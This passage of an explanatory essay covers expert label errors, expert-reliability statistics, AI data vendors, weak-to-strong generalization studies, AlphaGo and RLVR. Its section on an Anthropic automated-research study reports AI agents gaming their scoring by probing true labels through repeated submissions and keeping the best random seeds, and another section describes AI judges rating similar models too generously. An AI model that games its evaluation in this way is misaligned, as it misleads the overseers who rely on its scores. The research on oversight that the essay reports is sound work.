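| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology, text only | Published evidence contradicted 29% of answers |
| Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disputed about 18%, or 25% if one dissenter is enough |
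| Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | 200 from the whole exam, after an earlier round of corrections | Estimated expert disagreement of 15.4% |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 in physics | 16 answers were wrong or physically impossible |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | 668 sound as published, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain |

The figures differ partly because the reviewers applied different standards. Zhai and colleagues' 1,143 revisions include questions where only the explanation needed fixing, so they don't mean that almost half the answers were wrong.

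The corrections raised the scores of leading models from early 2026 by 7 to 10 percentage points on average. On questions whose wording or answer had changed, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%. Some of this rise came from the selection method, because Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as one sign that a question might be faulty.

The way the exam's creators chose questions probably increased the error rate. They accepted only questions that defeated leading models, and a question with a wrong official answer defeats almost any model. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong answer and models "fail" 95% of those, but fail only 15% of the sound ones. The share of wrong answers among the questions that pass the filter is then

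$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.95 \times 0.15} = 25\%$$

Ordinary exams contain errors too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on statistics exams and rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. In a high-school exam, two of the 25 official answers were wrong. This method can't find wrong official answers that the models also gave.

### From agreement to accuracy

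Under certain assumptions, we can estimate experts' accuracy from how often they agree. Suppose two experts answer yes-or-no questions, each is right with probability $p$, and their errors are independent. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement $a$ is

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2 \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

If two equally accurate experts answer yes-or-no questions independently and agree 72% of the time, each is right about 83% of the time. An accuracy of 17% would produce the same agreement rate, because two experts who are usually wrong also agree often, so we need other evidence to rule it out.

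The estimate is too high if the experts tend to make the same mistakes. Let $c$ be the amount by which the chance that both are wrong exceeds $(1-p)^2$, the chance if their errors were independent. Then

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2 + 2c$$

The reviewers described earlier all fall for a trap in 20% of analyses and are independently right about 87.5% of the others, so each is right 70% of the time overall. Two of them agree on every trap and on 78% of the other analyses, or 82.5% of all analyses. The first formula would convert this agreement rate into an accuracy of 90%, which is 20 percentage points too high.

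Errors in the labels also distort models' scores. If the labels are right 83% of the time, a perfect model scores only 83%. A model that is right 83% of the time, with errors independent of those in the labels, scores 72%. The measured difference between the two models is therefore 11 points, although the real difference is 17. On Humanity's Last Exam, if every disputed answer were wrong, a perfect model would score about 85%. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI call this kind of limit a noise ceiling.

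Shared errors can even make a test rank the worse of two models higher. Suppose a firm tests two models against the verdicts of one of the reviewers who fall for the traps. A perfect model matches the reviewer 70% of the time, while a model that falls for the same traps and is otherwise as accurate as the reviewers matches 82.5% of the time. When a model surpasses its teachers by avoiding their shared mistakes, a test based on their labels counts those correct answers as errors.

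In the eye study, poor labels made it hard to see that the models had improved. Krause and colleagues trained models on photographs of different resolutions to detect mild or worse disease. Higher resolution helped only slightly when the models were graded against the specialists' majority vote, but it raised the score from 0.952 to 0.984, where 1 is perfect, when they were graded against the consensus the specialists reached after discussion.

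### Settling disagreements

Adjudication resolves disagreements between experts. The experts can discuss a case until they agree, or a senior colleague can decide. In *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), two specialists graded each image separately. If they still disagreed after each had graded it three times, a senior specialist decided independently.

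Discussion helps when one expert has noticed something the others missed or knows something they don't. In reviews of Humanity's Last Exam, one reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that settled the question. Discussion can also clarify the standard. The retina specialists found that the official definitions left grey areas between grades, and many disagreements disappeared once they agreed on more precise definitions. But discussion can't correct a misconception that all the experts share, and a confident colleague may persuade the others of a wrong answer.

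Adjudication takes a lot of expert time, but adjudicating a small set of images can be enough to improve a model. Krause and colleagues adjudicated a set equal to 0.22% of their training data and used it to choose between versions of their model. This improved the model substantially, even though the other 1.6 million images kept their original labels.

When measuring how good experts are, it helps to judge each one against a standard they didn't help set. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three chief physicians independently checked a model's answers against a rubric. The researchers compared each physician's judgments with those of the other two, and a fourth physician decided wherever those two disagreed.

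### Estimating each expert's reliability

When discussion is too expensive, we can combine the experts' verdicts statistically. A majority vote counts everyone equally, but it is better to give more reliable experts more weight. With three or more experts, we can estimate their reliability without knowing any correct answers.

Call the three statisticians from the earlier voting example A, B and C. They are right about 60%, 70% and 80% of yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. A and B will agree 54% of the time, A and C 56%, and B and C 62%. Let $s = 2p - 1$ measure how much better than guessing an expert is. For any pair, $2a - 1$ equals the product of their two values of $s$. This gives 0.08 for A and B, 0.12 for A and C, and 0.24 for B and C, so

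$$s_C^2 = \frac{0.12 \times 0.24}{0.08} = 0.36$$

Then $s_C$ is 0.6, which means that C is right 80% of the time.

Dawid and Skene (1979) developed a more general method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. It allows any number of categories, and allows an expert to be better at recognising some than others. It works as follows:

1. Take the majority verdict on each case as a first guess at the truth.
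2. Use these guesses to estimate how often each expert gives each verdict when a particular answer is true.
3. Use those rates to recalculate how likely each answer is in each case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that the true answer is $j$ is

$$P(j \mid \text{verdicts}) \;\propto\; P(j)\prod_k \pi^{(k)}_{j}(l_k)$$

Here $P(j)$ is how common answer $j$ is, $l_k$ is expert $k$'s verdict, and $\pi^{(k)}_j(l_k)$ is how often that expert gives that verdict when $j$ is the true answer.

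Suppose A and B call an analysis sound and C calls it flawed, and both answers are equally common. The odds that it is sound are

$$\frac{0.6}{0.4} \times \frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} = 0.875$$

or a probability of 47%, so the method narrowly sides with C against the majority. With these three statisticians it always follows C, and is right 80% of the time instead of the majority's 78.8%. The gain is larger when a few good experts work alongside many careless ones.

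The method assumes that the experts' errors are independent. If A and B learned the same mistaken rule, they will agree unusually often, and the method may rate them as reliable and C as unreliable.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

Even unanimous experts can be wrong, so we need some reason besides their agreement to trust them. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about how far to trust expert intuition. Kahneman studied errors of judgment, while Klein studied people such as firefighters who make good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough for available cues to indicate what will happen, and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

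Chess meets both conditions, but forecasting political events many years ahead meets neither, since the cues are weak and the results come too late to learn from. Kahneman and Klein also warn that experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right, because people can feel as sure about a pattern that isn't there as about a real one.

Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth gives the example of a doctor who was admired for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined patients by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands in between, so he was infecting them himself. His predictions kept coming true, which made him more confident in his method.

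The statisticians get prompt feedback on some of their work. A coding mistake, for example, may make the program fail at once. But a district seldom finds out what the tutoring achieved, so the only feedback a statistician gets on her choice of comparison may be whether the client liked the report. Even after twenty years, her intuition about which comparisons are sound may have had little chance to improve. The firm could have its statisticians practice on invented datasets where it knows the true effect, and tell them right away how close they came.

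### How developers buy expert data

AI developers get much of their expert data from specialist companies. The best known are Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Josh Dzieza's report *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026), published in The Verge and New York Magazine, draws on interviews with more than 30 people who produce this data.

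The companies' claims about their size are hard to compare. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody (2026), announced \$750 million in new funding at a valuation of \$20 billion and wrote that more than five million experts in the company's network were being paid to train AI. But Mercor told The New York Times, in an article by Lora Kelley (2026), *The work of helping AI destroy work*, that it pays 30,000 contractors more than \$4 million a day. That averages about \$133 a day per contractor. The 30,000 contractors are less than 1% of the five million experts, so most of the network is presumably not working at any given time.

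Dzieza recounts how the companies' product has changed. Workers used to write the replies that a helpful chatbot should give and rate the chatbot's own attempts. Models trained this way sounded intelligent but were often unreliable. They improved faster at programming, where a computer can test the result, so developers began paying professionals to write rubrics that could serve as tests in other fields.

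Workers now write rubrics, check other people's, and use them to grade models. They still write ideal answers, and some also write out the reasoning behind each step as though a chatbot were thinking aloud. This written reasoning may differ considerably from how the expert reached the answer, given how much the surgeons left out when they explained their work.

Some projects also pay for "stumpers", requests that a model can't handle. These raise the same problem as Humanity's Last Exam, because an ambiguous request or a faulty rubric can make a good model appear to fail.

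Working conditions may also affect the data. One writer Dzieza interviewed had answered an advertisement offering at least \$45 an hour. A later project paid her \$8 an hour less than a similar earlier one and gave her the same amount of time to defeat the model. Nearly all the Mercor workers he spoke to described growing demands, shorter deadlines and falling pay. A television writer whose activity was tracked to the second switched off the software and worked unpaid to appear faster, so the records understate how long his tasks took.

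The data companies forbid workers to use AI because their clients are paying for human expertise, but some workers use it anyway. A retail specialist whose time per task had fallen from eight hours to three and a half asked ChatGPT and Copilot how to change a request so that the chatbots would fail at it. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded AI-written and, if it did, had that chatbot rewrite it. Employees of the data companies told Dzieza that removing AI-written work is a constant struggle. These interviews don't establish how often workers use AI.

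### Which faults more data cures

Like voting, collecting more labels reduces random error but can't remove a bias that the experts share. Suppose several statisticians estimate the effect of tutoring. If their shared bias is $b$, their individual estimates vary around it with standard deviation $\sigma$, and we average $n$ of them, the typical error is

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

If estimates have a bias of 3 points and a standard deviation of 4, a single estimate is typically off by 5 points. The average of 16 estimates is off by about 3.2, and the average of 1,600 is still off by about 3.

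Likewise, if the statisticians all learned to adjust for any available test score, training a model on more of their repairs will only teach it that mistake more firmly.

The way companies buy data can turn random errors into shared ones. Workers who misread a case independently tend to make different mistakes, but if they all ask the same chatbot, they may make the same one, and high agreement among them may be a sign of copying. A faulty instruction or a badly written rubric can also lead everyone who follows it to the same mistake.

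A firm can estimate random error by giving the same 100 drafts to two statisticians who don't confer. To detect bias that the statisticians share, it needs a standard that doesn't depend on their opinions. For example, some districts assign tutoring places by lottery, which gives a fair estimate of the tutoring's effect. The firm could hide the lottery results, have its statisticians estimate the effect by comparing the tutored pupils with pupils who weren't in the lottery, and check whether their estimates are consistently too high or too low.

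## Can a weaker teacher train a stronger student?

So far, the statisticians have known more about data analysis than the model they train. If a model overtook them, their labels would contain mistakes that the model could have avoided, and training on those labels might teach it to repeat them. This was hard to study directly in 2023, when people could still judge most of what models did. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, therefore used a small language model in place of the human supervisor.

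### A small model in place of a person

The experiment has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on a task's true labels. This model is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher label new examples, some of which it will get wrong.
3. Fine-tune a much larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on true labels, to find out what it can do with perfect supervision.

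The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how far the student gets from the teacher's score towards the score of the copy trained on true labels:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{copy trained on true labels} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the copy trained on true labels 80%, the PGR is 0.5. The research group EleutherAI points out that a student that imitated its teacher perfectly, including its mistakes, would have a PGR of 0. Weak-to-strong generalization means the student's PGR is above 0.

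Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

| Task | PGR from ordinary fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
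| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, but sometimes above 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than its teacher |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people preferred | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | First training the student on the text of the conversations, without the preferences |

The confidence reward was the most effective of these remedies. It adds a loss term that favours confident answers even when they contradict the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It could hurt performance when the two models were close in size.

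The third task, reward modelling, is the closest to judgment and had the worst results. A reward model predicts people's preferences, and developers use those predictions as the score in RL. The "true" labels in this task are people's choices, so even a PGR of 1 would mean only that the student had learned to agree with people, not that it judged better than they do. Burns and colleagues left open why the results were so much worse on this task than on the language questions.

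### Why the student can beat its teacher

One explanation is that the student already represents the right concept. A large model may have learned during pretraining what makes two groups of pupils comparable. If a teacher labels analyses "sound" or "flawed" with 80% accuracy, that concept may fit the labels better than anything else the student can easily find. The student then only has to learn from the labels which of its concepts to use.

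Two results support this. With five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, the largest models did about as well on many language tasks as they did after fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues also found that training on the teacher's flawed labels made the right answers easier to read from a model's internal activations. A weighted sum of these activations, fitted to true labels, was 72% accurate on the pretrained model and 78% accurate after the model had trained on the flawed labels, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on true labels.

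The other explanation is that a teacher's mistakes can be hard to learn. Larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller students did, although all were trained to copy the teacher. To test how much this matters, Burns and colleagues built artificial teachers that were equally accurate but made different kinds of error. When the errors were random, the student became much more accurate than its labels because random mistakes average out, as they can when a model learns from many experts. When the teacher used a subset of the student's own internal features, so that the student could copy it exactly, the student barely improved on it.

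Even a student that starts well may learn the teacher's errors if training continues. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the first pass through the data was complete. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment required true labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, also warns against training too long and finds that the student's performance depends on how accurate the teacher is and how well the teacher's confidence matches its accuracy.

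### What disagreement can guarantee

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions a student improves on its teacher by at least the amount they still disagree after training. For tasks with numerical answers, let $f$ be the truth, $g$ the teacher's answer and $s$ the student's. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s-f)^2\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[(g-f)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(s-g)^2\big]$$

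The last term is the misfit, the error that remains when the student has matched the teacher's labels as closely as it can.

Suppose tutoring raises scores by 2 points in both small and large districts, which are equally common. A student can represent only one estimate for all districts, so it learns the average of its teacher's two estimates. The table shows what it learns from two teachers.

| | Teacher A | Teacher B |
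|---|---|---|
| Estimate for small districts | 5 | 5 |
| Estimate for large districts | 1 | 3 |
| Teacher's average squared error | 5 | 5 |
| Student's estimate for all districts | 3 | 4 |
| Misfit | 4 | 1 |
| Student's average squared error | 1 | 4 |

In both columns, the student's error equals the teacher's error minus the misfit. The student can't reproduce a difference between small and large districts, so that part of the error disappears. But the student still learns the teacher's tendency to estimate too high.

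The proof is geometric, with each possible set of answers represented as a point. Training moves the student to the point nearest the teacher among those it can reach. Suppose the student can also reach the truth and every point on the line from itself to the truth. Then the angle at the student between the teacher and the truth must be at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a small step towards the truth would bring the student closer to the teacher, but the student is already as close as it can get. The inequality then follows as in Pythagoras's theorem.

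The model can always represent the points on that line if training changes only its last layer, but not necessarily if training changes the whole network. Charikar and colleagues show that the result still holds approximately if the model can only nearly represent the truth or the data is limited. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification, including the kind of loss that language models use.

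Disagreement with the teacher helps only if it remains after the student has been trained to fit the teacher's labels. A student that disagreed at random would gain nothing, and one flexible enough to fit every label would have no remaining disagreement, or misfit, and so no guaranteed gain.

### Equally accurate teachers can have different value

Teachers A and B are equally accurate, but A's student has a quarter of the error of B's student. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) develops this point into a theory of how to choose among several weak teachers. In the paper's example, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in each of two situations, but the student's is 3 in the first and 6 in the second. In the second situation, the student does worse than its teachers, which can happen when it cannot match the truth.

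Li and Cai also prove that the teachers' labels alone, however many there are, aren't enough to determine which teacher to use. In the tutoring example, suppose the true effect is 4 points and the teachers give the same estimates as before. Student A still has an error of 1, but student B is now exactly right. The estimates are identical in the two cases, so they can't show that teacher A is better in one and teacher B in the other.

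A few true labels can be enough to choose a good mix of teachers. Li and Cai show that the expected loss from choosing the wrong mix is at most proportional to $d/n$, where $n$ is the number of true labels and $d$ is at most one less than the number of teachers. Quadrupling the number of true labels cuts that limit to a quarter. For true labels, the firm could use results from districts that assigned tutoring places by lottery.

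The theory covers squared error and students that respond linearly to their labels, which excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a whole network. The experiments all use simulated data. In one, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the teacher's errors had no particular pattern and 0.34 when they did. Nobody yet knows which figure better describes real experts.

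### When teacher and student make the same mistakes

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. "Weak" here refers to size. The small teachers had already trained on true labels and initially performed better than their students.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
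| Teacher | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the teacher's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on true labels | 86.3% |
| Estimated limit if the student also learned everything the teacher knew | 89.2% |

These averages give a PGR of about 0.46. The last row shows that a PGR of 1 isn't a true ceiling, because a small teacher can correctly answer questions that its student gets wrong even after training on true labels. On those questions, the student trained on the teacher's labels was right 42.2% of the time.

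A student learns less from a teacher that makes the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same answers, correcting for chance agreement much as kappa does. The more similar the teacher and student were before training, the less the student gained (a correlation of −0.85). The correlation weakened to −0.35 after accounting for the difference in their accuracy, so similarity explains only part of the variation.

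Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this trend continues, adding more AI teachers will remove less error than it would if their mistakes were independent.

Models also grade similar models generously. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, estimated that a smaller Qwen model was right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. All nine judges favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after Goel and colleagues accounted for accuracy. A firm that used AI judges to check a student model could therefore miss errors that the judges and the student share.

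### Predicting which labels are right

*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (September 2026) still described weak supervision as typically recovering only part of the gap. One way to recover more is to discard the labels most likely to be wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether each label is correct. The student then trains only on the labels with the highest predicted accuracy.

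The table compares three sets of training labels of equal size.

| Task and models | Teacher | Student before training | Random teacher labels | Trusted teacher labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3-0.6B teaching 14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| AIME mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B teaching 8B | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-0.6B teaching 14B | 6.9% | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
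| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-1B teaching 13B | 28.5% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

The general knowledge results also show a weakness of PGR. The student was so far ahead of its teacher that it had a PGR of 0.78 before any training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring improvement from the untrained student.

In the third row, trusted labels worked better than true ones. The trust function had selected easier puzzles, and some moves that the dataset marked as wrong were stronger than the official answers. When the researchers kept the same puzzles but restored the official answers, the score fell only from 44.1% to 43.6%, so the choice of puzzles mattered more than the change in labels. They also trained a chain of Qwen models in which each model taught the next. The last student reached 48.2%, compared with 40.0% for the same model trained on true labels.

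The trust function itself needs true labels to learn from. These can come from a different dataset, but accuracy dropped when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. A firm could train a trust function on analyses whose correct conclusions it knew, but might not be able to rely on it for new kinds of analysis.

### Using a weak model for more than its answers

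A weak model may be able to criticise work that it couldn't do. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a strong model answer a question, a weak model comment on the answer, and the strong model revise it. On 60 AIME problems, a critic that could solve only 40% raised the strong model's score from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems.

Another experiment, with other models, tested the effect of bad critiques by deliberately reusing ones that had led the strong model to change a correct answer to a wrong one. The table shows how often at least one of 16 attempts was right.

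| Test | Strong model alone | With critiques | With misleading critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 83.8% | 90.4% | 83.3% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 77.8% | 90.8% | 88.0% |

Misleading critiques eliminated the gain on the science questions but left most of it on IFEval, which suggests that much of the benefit there came from having a second try. Testing revision without any critique would have shown how much.

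Jin and colleagues then trained a strong model to answer as it would have after a helpful critique. Its accuracy on new science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. They kept only critiques that led to a correct revision, so this method too needs an answer key.

Developers can also transfer what a small model learned in training to a stronger one without copying the small model's answers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) started with a student that scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 and a smaller teacher whose score RL had raised from 28.5% to 51.3%. Training the student to copy the teacher lowered its score to about 50%. When they instead trained the student on the change that RL had made in the teacher, it reached 63.1%.

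In its simplest form, the method multiplies the student's probability for each answer by the ratio of the teacher's probabilities after and before RL, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose RL raised the teacher's probability of choosing the right comparison group from 10% to 20%, and lowered the alternative from 90% to 80%. A student that starts at 40% would move to

$$\frac{0.4 \times \frac{0.2}{0.1}}{0.4 \times \frac{0.2}{0.1} + 0.6 \times \frac{0.8}{0.9}} = 60\%$$

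whereas copying the teacher would take it down to 20%. The teacher still has to improve first, and here its RL used mathematical answers that a program could check.

Such gains can extend to other subjects. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student that trained only on mathematics improved from 38.9% to 56.5% on GPQA-Diamond, passing its small teacher's score of 51.8%.

### AI agents take on the problem

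*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used AI agents to search for better methods. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, each starting with a different general direction, and shared their findings on a forum. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days and 800 combined hours of work, which cost about \$18,000.

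One of their methods, which scored 0.78, combines the teacher's label with the untrained student's own leaning, weighted by an estimate of how reliable the teacher is on that kind of case. Suppose the student gives answer A a probability of 70%, but the teacher chooses B and is right 60% of the time. The odds in favour of A are

$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx 1.56$$

or a probability of 61%, so the corrected label is A. The student trains on these corrected labels, and its new predictions help to correct them again. Another method, which scored 0.93, rewards the student for confident verdicts that stay the same when the two answers swap places. Both make heavy use of what the student already knows.

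The agents had no access to the true labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR each time. They gamed the scoring in several ways, none of which the researchers had foreseen. They could work out the true label for a case by changing their prediction for it and checking whether the score rose. They also trained models from many random starting points and kept whichever scored best. On mathematics questions, they discovered that the most common answer was usually correct, and on programming questions they ran the programs.

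The scores gave the agents information about the true labels, so the 0.97 does not cleanly measure what a student can learn from a weak teacher alone. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the researchers tuned existing methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. Tasks that the agents had not worked on provide better evidence. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming with some changes to its settings, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming.

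Wen and colleagues also trained a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with the method that had scored 0.78, using Anthropic's production training system. The method improved the score by only half a point, within the margin of error. The model's initial leanings between answers were too weak to correct many labels. In the example above, a student that gave A a probability of only 52% would end up at 42%, and the method would keep the teacher's label. The researchers suspect they could have drawn out stronger leanings, for instance by letting the model reason before it chose. They don't report a production test of the method that reached 0.97.

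### People as the weaker teachers

Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic about human teachers, because a model that has read a lot of human writing may find human mistakes easy to imitate. The students in the experiments had much less practice at predicting the mistakes of the small language models that taught them. Since the training loss rewards only agreement with the labels, it would favour a student that predicted what a statistician would say over one that learned which analyses are sound.

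Pretraining may also have made the tasks artificially easy. The students had probably read human discussions of many of the same questions, so the correct answers were familiar. Knowledge that no person has would not be in that text, and might be harder to bring out. Burns and colleagues tested this with image models that had learned from pictures without labels. A teacher with 56.6% accuracy trained a student to 64.2%, compared with 74.9% for the same student trained on true labels. The PGR was 0.42, so weak-to-strong generalization doesn't depend entirely on having seen people's answers.

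The most practical difficulty is that true labels may not exist for work that people can't judge reliably. Without them, nobody can calculate a PGR or tell when a student starts to learn its teacher's errors. Trust functions, the filter for critiques and the agents' scoring system also relied on known answers.

Burns and colleagues suggest testing the analogy by having schoolchildren of about eight supervise a strong model on questions that adults can answer. The statisticians' firm could run a similar test by extending its check against the tutoring lotteries. It would train a model on the estimates its statisticians made without seeing the lottery results. If the model's estimates for new districts were closer to the lottery results than the statisticians' estimates, the model would have surpassed its human teachers on a question of judgment. The firm would still have to assume that the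 same holds in districts that never ran a lottery.

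## What kind of training goes beyond demonstrations?

Pooling experts and learning from weak teachers can both produce a model that outperforms the people who trained it, but the training still rewards agreement with somebody's answers. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) adds a second source of feedback. Its program learns by observing an imperfect expert but is also rewarded for its own performance on the task, and it stops following the expert when it estimates that it can do better alone.

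Training a language model beyond demonstrations requires a similar source of scores. A program can check the model's results, a developer can infer a goal from how people rank its outputs, or experts can write a rubric. Each method sets a different ceiling on the model's judgment.

### Go with and without human games

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe how they trained the Go program AlphaGo in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*. They first trained a network to predict strong players' moves, then improved it with reinforcement learning on games it played against itself. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the version trained only to imitate.

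*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules and started from random play. In each position, its network suggested moves and estimated the chance of winning, and a search program used these to look ahead. The search usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network's suggestions towards the search's choice, and its estimates towards the game's actual result. In a sense AlphaGo Zero still learned by imitation, but it imitated its own search, which got stronger as the network improved.

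Elo ratings measure playing strength. A lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 91%.

| Program | Human games in training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat leading professionals online in 2017 | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |
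| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master started from human games and still became far stronger than any human, so demonstrations need not impose a ceiling if reinforcement learning follows them. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, was rated higher still, but the two programs also differed in design, so the gap doesn't prove that human games held Master back. A closer comparison used two networks of the same design, one trained on human games and the other through self-play. The network trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught one was beating it within a day.

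The last row shows that search contributed about 2,100 points. All of this relied on the rules of Go, which make it possible to determine the winner of any finished game with almost no effort. There is no comparable rule for scoring an analysis of a tutoring programme.

### Rewards that a program can check

RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) applies the idea to language models. The model attempts a problem several times, and a program gives each attempt 1 if the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. In the most common algorithm, GRPO, the training signal for attempt $i$ is

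$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then favours the right attempts over the wrong ones, and no expert has to show how to solve the problem.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) teaches a model anything new. They compared models before and after RLVR using pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts, in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics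 test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

For example, suppose a model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After RLVR, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the original model would almost certainly solve both problems, but the trained model can solve only A.

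Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR is limited by the abilities of the original model. They also found that the original model would have been quite likely to write the same solutions as the trained model, although they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, training on a stronger model's solutions raised scores regardless of how many attempts the model was allowed. On this account, demonstrations can add abilities that RLVR can't, because RLVR only makes existing abilities more reliable.

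### The replies to Yue and colleagues

One reply is that some of the correct answers were lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports that an original model often reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, and proposes counting an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read the original model's solutions to 25 school problems that it rarely solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, since a guess almost never passes every test.

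Another reply is that pass@256 can fall even while a model is learning. Suppose a model solves a problem once in eight attempts. It would almost certainly solve the problem within 256, so more training on it can't raise pass@256, but can still narrow the range of solutions the model tries. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, showed how this plays out. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through their data, the single-attempt score rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 dropped from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the original model had failed 256 times did become solvable, but the model lost a larger number that it could solve before. When the researchers trained only on problems with no correct attempt so far, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult tests. (Wrong answers scored −1 in their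 setup, so the model could still learn to avoid them.)

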